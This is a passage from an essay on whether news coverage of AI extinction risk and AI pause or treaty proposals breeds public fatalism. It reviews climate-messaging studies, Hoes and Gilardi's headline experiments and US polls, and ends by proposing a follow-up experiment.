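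Hornsey and Fielding (2016), in *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, found that optimistic news about progress on carbon emissions made people less distressed and therefore less motivated to help. Headlines about AI companies agreeing to slow down may have a similar effect, since readers who concluded that the companies were handling the problem would feel better and see less reason to ask for inspectors.

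In the largest test, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tried 11 kinds of message on 59,440 people in 63 countries, and the effects depended on what they measured. Gloomy messages raised people's willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12 percent. No message persuaded people to do more of a tedious task that got real trees planted, and several made them do less. The fact that people share an alarming article is therefore poor evidence that it moved anyone to act.

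These findings apply only partly to AI. Each cut in emissions helps a little, whereas a treaty that almost prevented superintelligence could still fail completely. Americans have also argued about climate change along party lines for decades, while majorities of both parties think AI is moving too fast. Opinions about AI may be easier to change, in either direction.

### Testing headlines on readers

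The best experiment on AI warnings tests the complaint by Lennard and other critics that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online studies in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They randomly assigned people to read five headlines, with opening lines, about AI's extinction risk, its immediate harms or its benefits, or to a control group that read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the results.

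Headlines about extinction made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first study and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 percent of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale, the increase was proportionally smaller, at 0.31 points, and was no longer statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

Reading about extinction did not consistently make people less worried about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The only sign of distraction was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third study, with 4,800 people, they rated it 0.11 points higher, which could easily have been chance.

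This is good evidence against the claim that readers who worry more about one risk must worry less about others, but it doesn't settle Lennard's complaint about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that warnings about extinction could still draw funding, expertise or regulators' attention away from other harms without changing what the public thinks.

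Hoes and Gilardi had everyone in the extinction group read about the danger but did not give half of them a remedy as well, so the experiment lacks the comparison that is important for understanding fatalism. Their first study did ask whether people would sign a petition for responsible AI development, which is closer to action than a rating of risk. The article concentrates on the risk ratings, but the data are public, so another researcher could check whether alarming headlines made people more or less willing to sign.

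Hoes and Gilardi's participants also read headlines for only a few minutes in a survey, so the study can't show the effect of reading about extinction every morning for a month, which would be more likely to lead to despair.

### Can anyone blame an article?

These polls and experiments do not link any particular article about a pause or treaty to fatalism. The pollsters did not record which articles people had read, and Hoes and Gilardi did not measure whether readers thought a remedy was possible. The polls show that fear, distrust and pessimistic expectations are common, so fatalism may be common too. But they do not show how often one person holds all the beliefs that fatalism requires, or where those beliefs came from.

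News coverage is only one possible reason for gloom about AI. Others include people's jobs, their electricity bills and their low opinion of Congress. Some people were gloomy in general before AI became a political issue. In YouGov's second poll in April 2023, 18 percent thought the human race was at least somewhat likely to end within ten years, from any cause. Fatalists may also seek out bleak articles, in which case readers of bleak news would be more fatalistic even if the news had no effect on them.

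How people talk about AI may also affect whether they think anyone controls it. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the three main debates they identified was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. Taking either side assumes that people can change the speed, which is some evidence against a general belief in inevitability. But AI professionals have far more influence over the speed than most newspaper readers. The professionals also struggled to decide who was responsible for AI's effects on society, so other readers may well have trouble working out whom to ask for a pause.

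People also seem not to have given up on influencing AI where they live. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) compares two surveys of about 1,300 US adults, most of whom took part in both. Between the late winter and the summer of 2026, opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent, a change within the margin of error. One explanation is that people respond more strongly to a remedy they can realistically get, since a town can refuse a data centre. But the rise could also come from concern about noise, water and electricity bills rather than superintelligence.

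Researchers could test the effect of an article directly with a fairly simple experiment. They could take the invented news paragraph about 400 scientists and a film star from the beginning, and add the sentence about inspectors for a random half of readers. They would then ask all four kinds of question, including whether a treaty could work and whether people like the reader could help to get one. Another pair of versions could include or omit the claim that China will build superintelligence first. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 50 to 55 percent in the share of readers who believe a treaty could work, the researchers would need about 1,560 readers for each version. They should also ask again a few weeks later, since a belief that fades within days is unlikely to turn readers into fatalists or activists.
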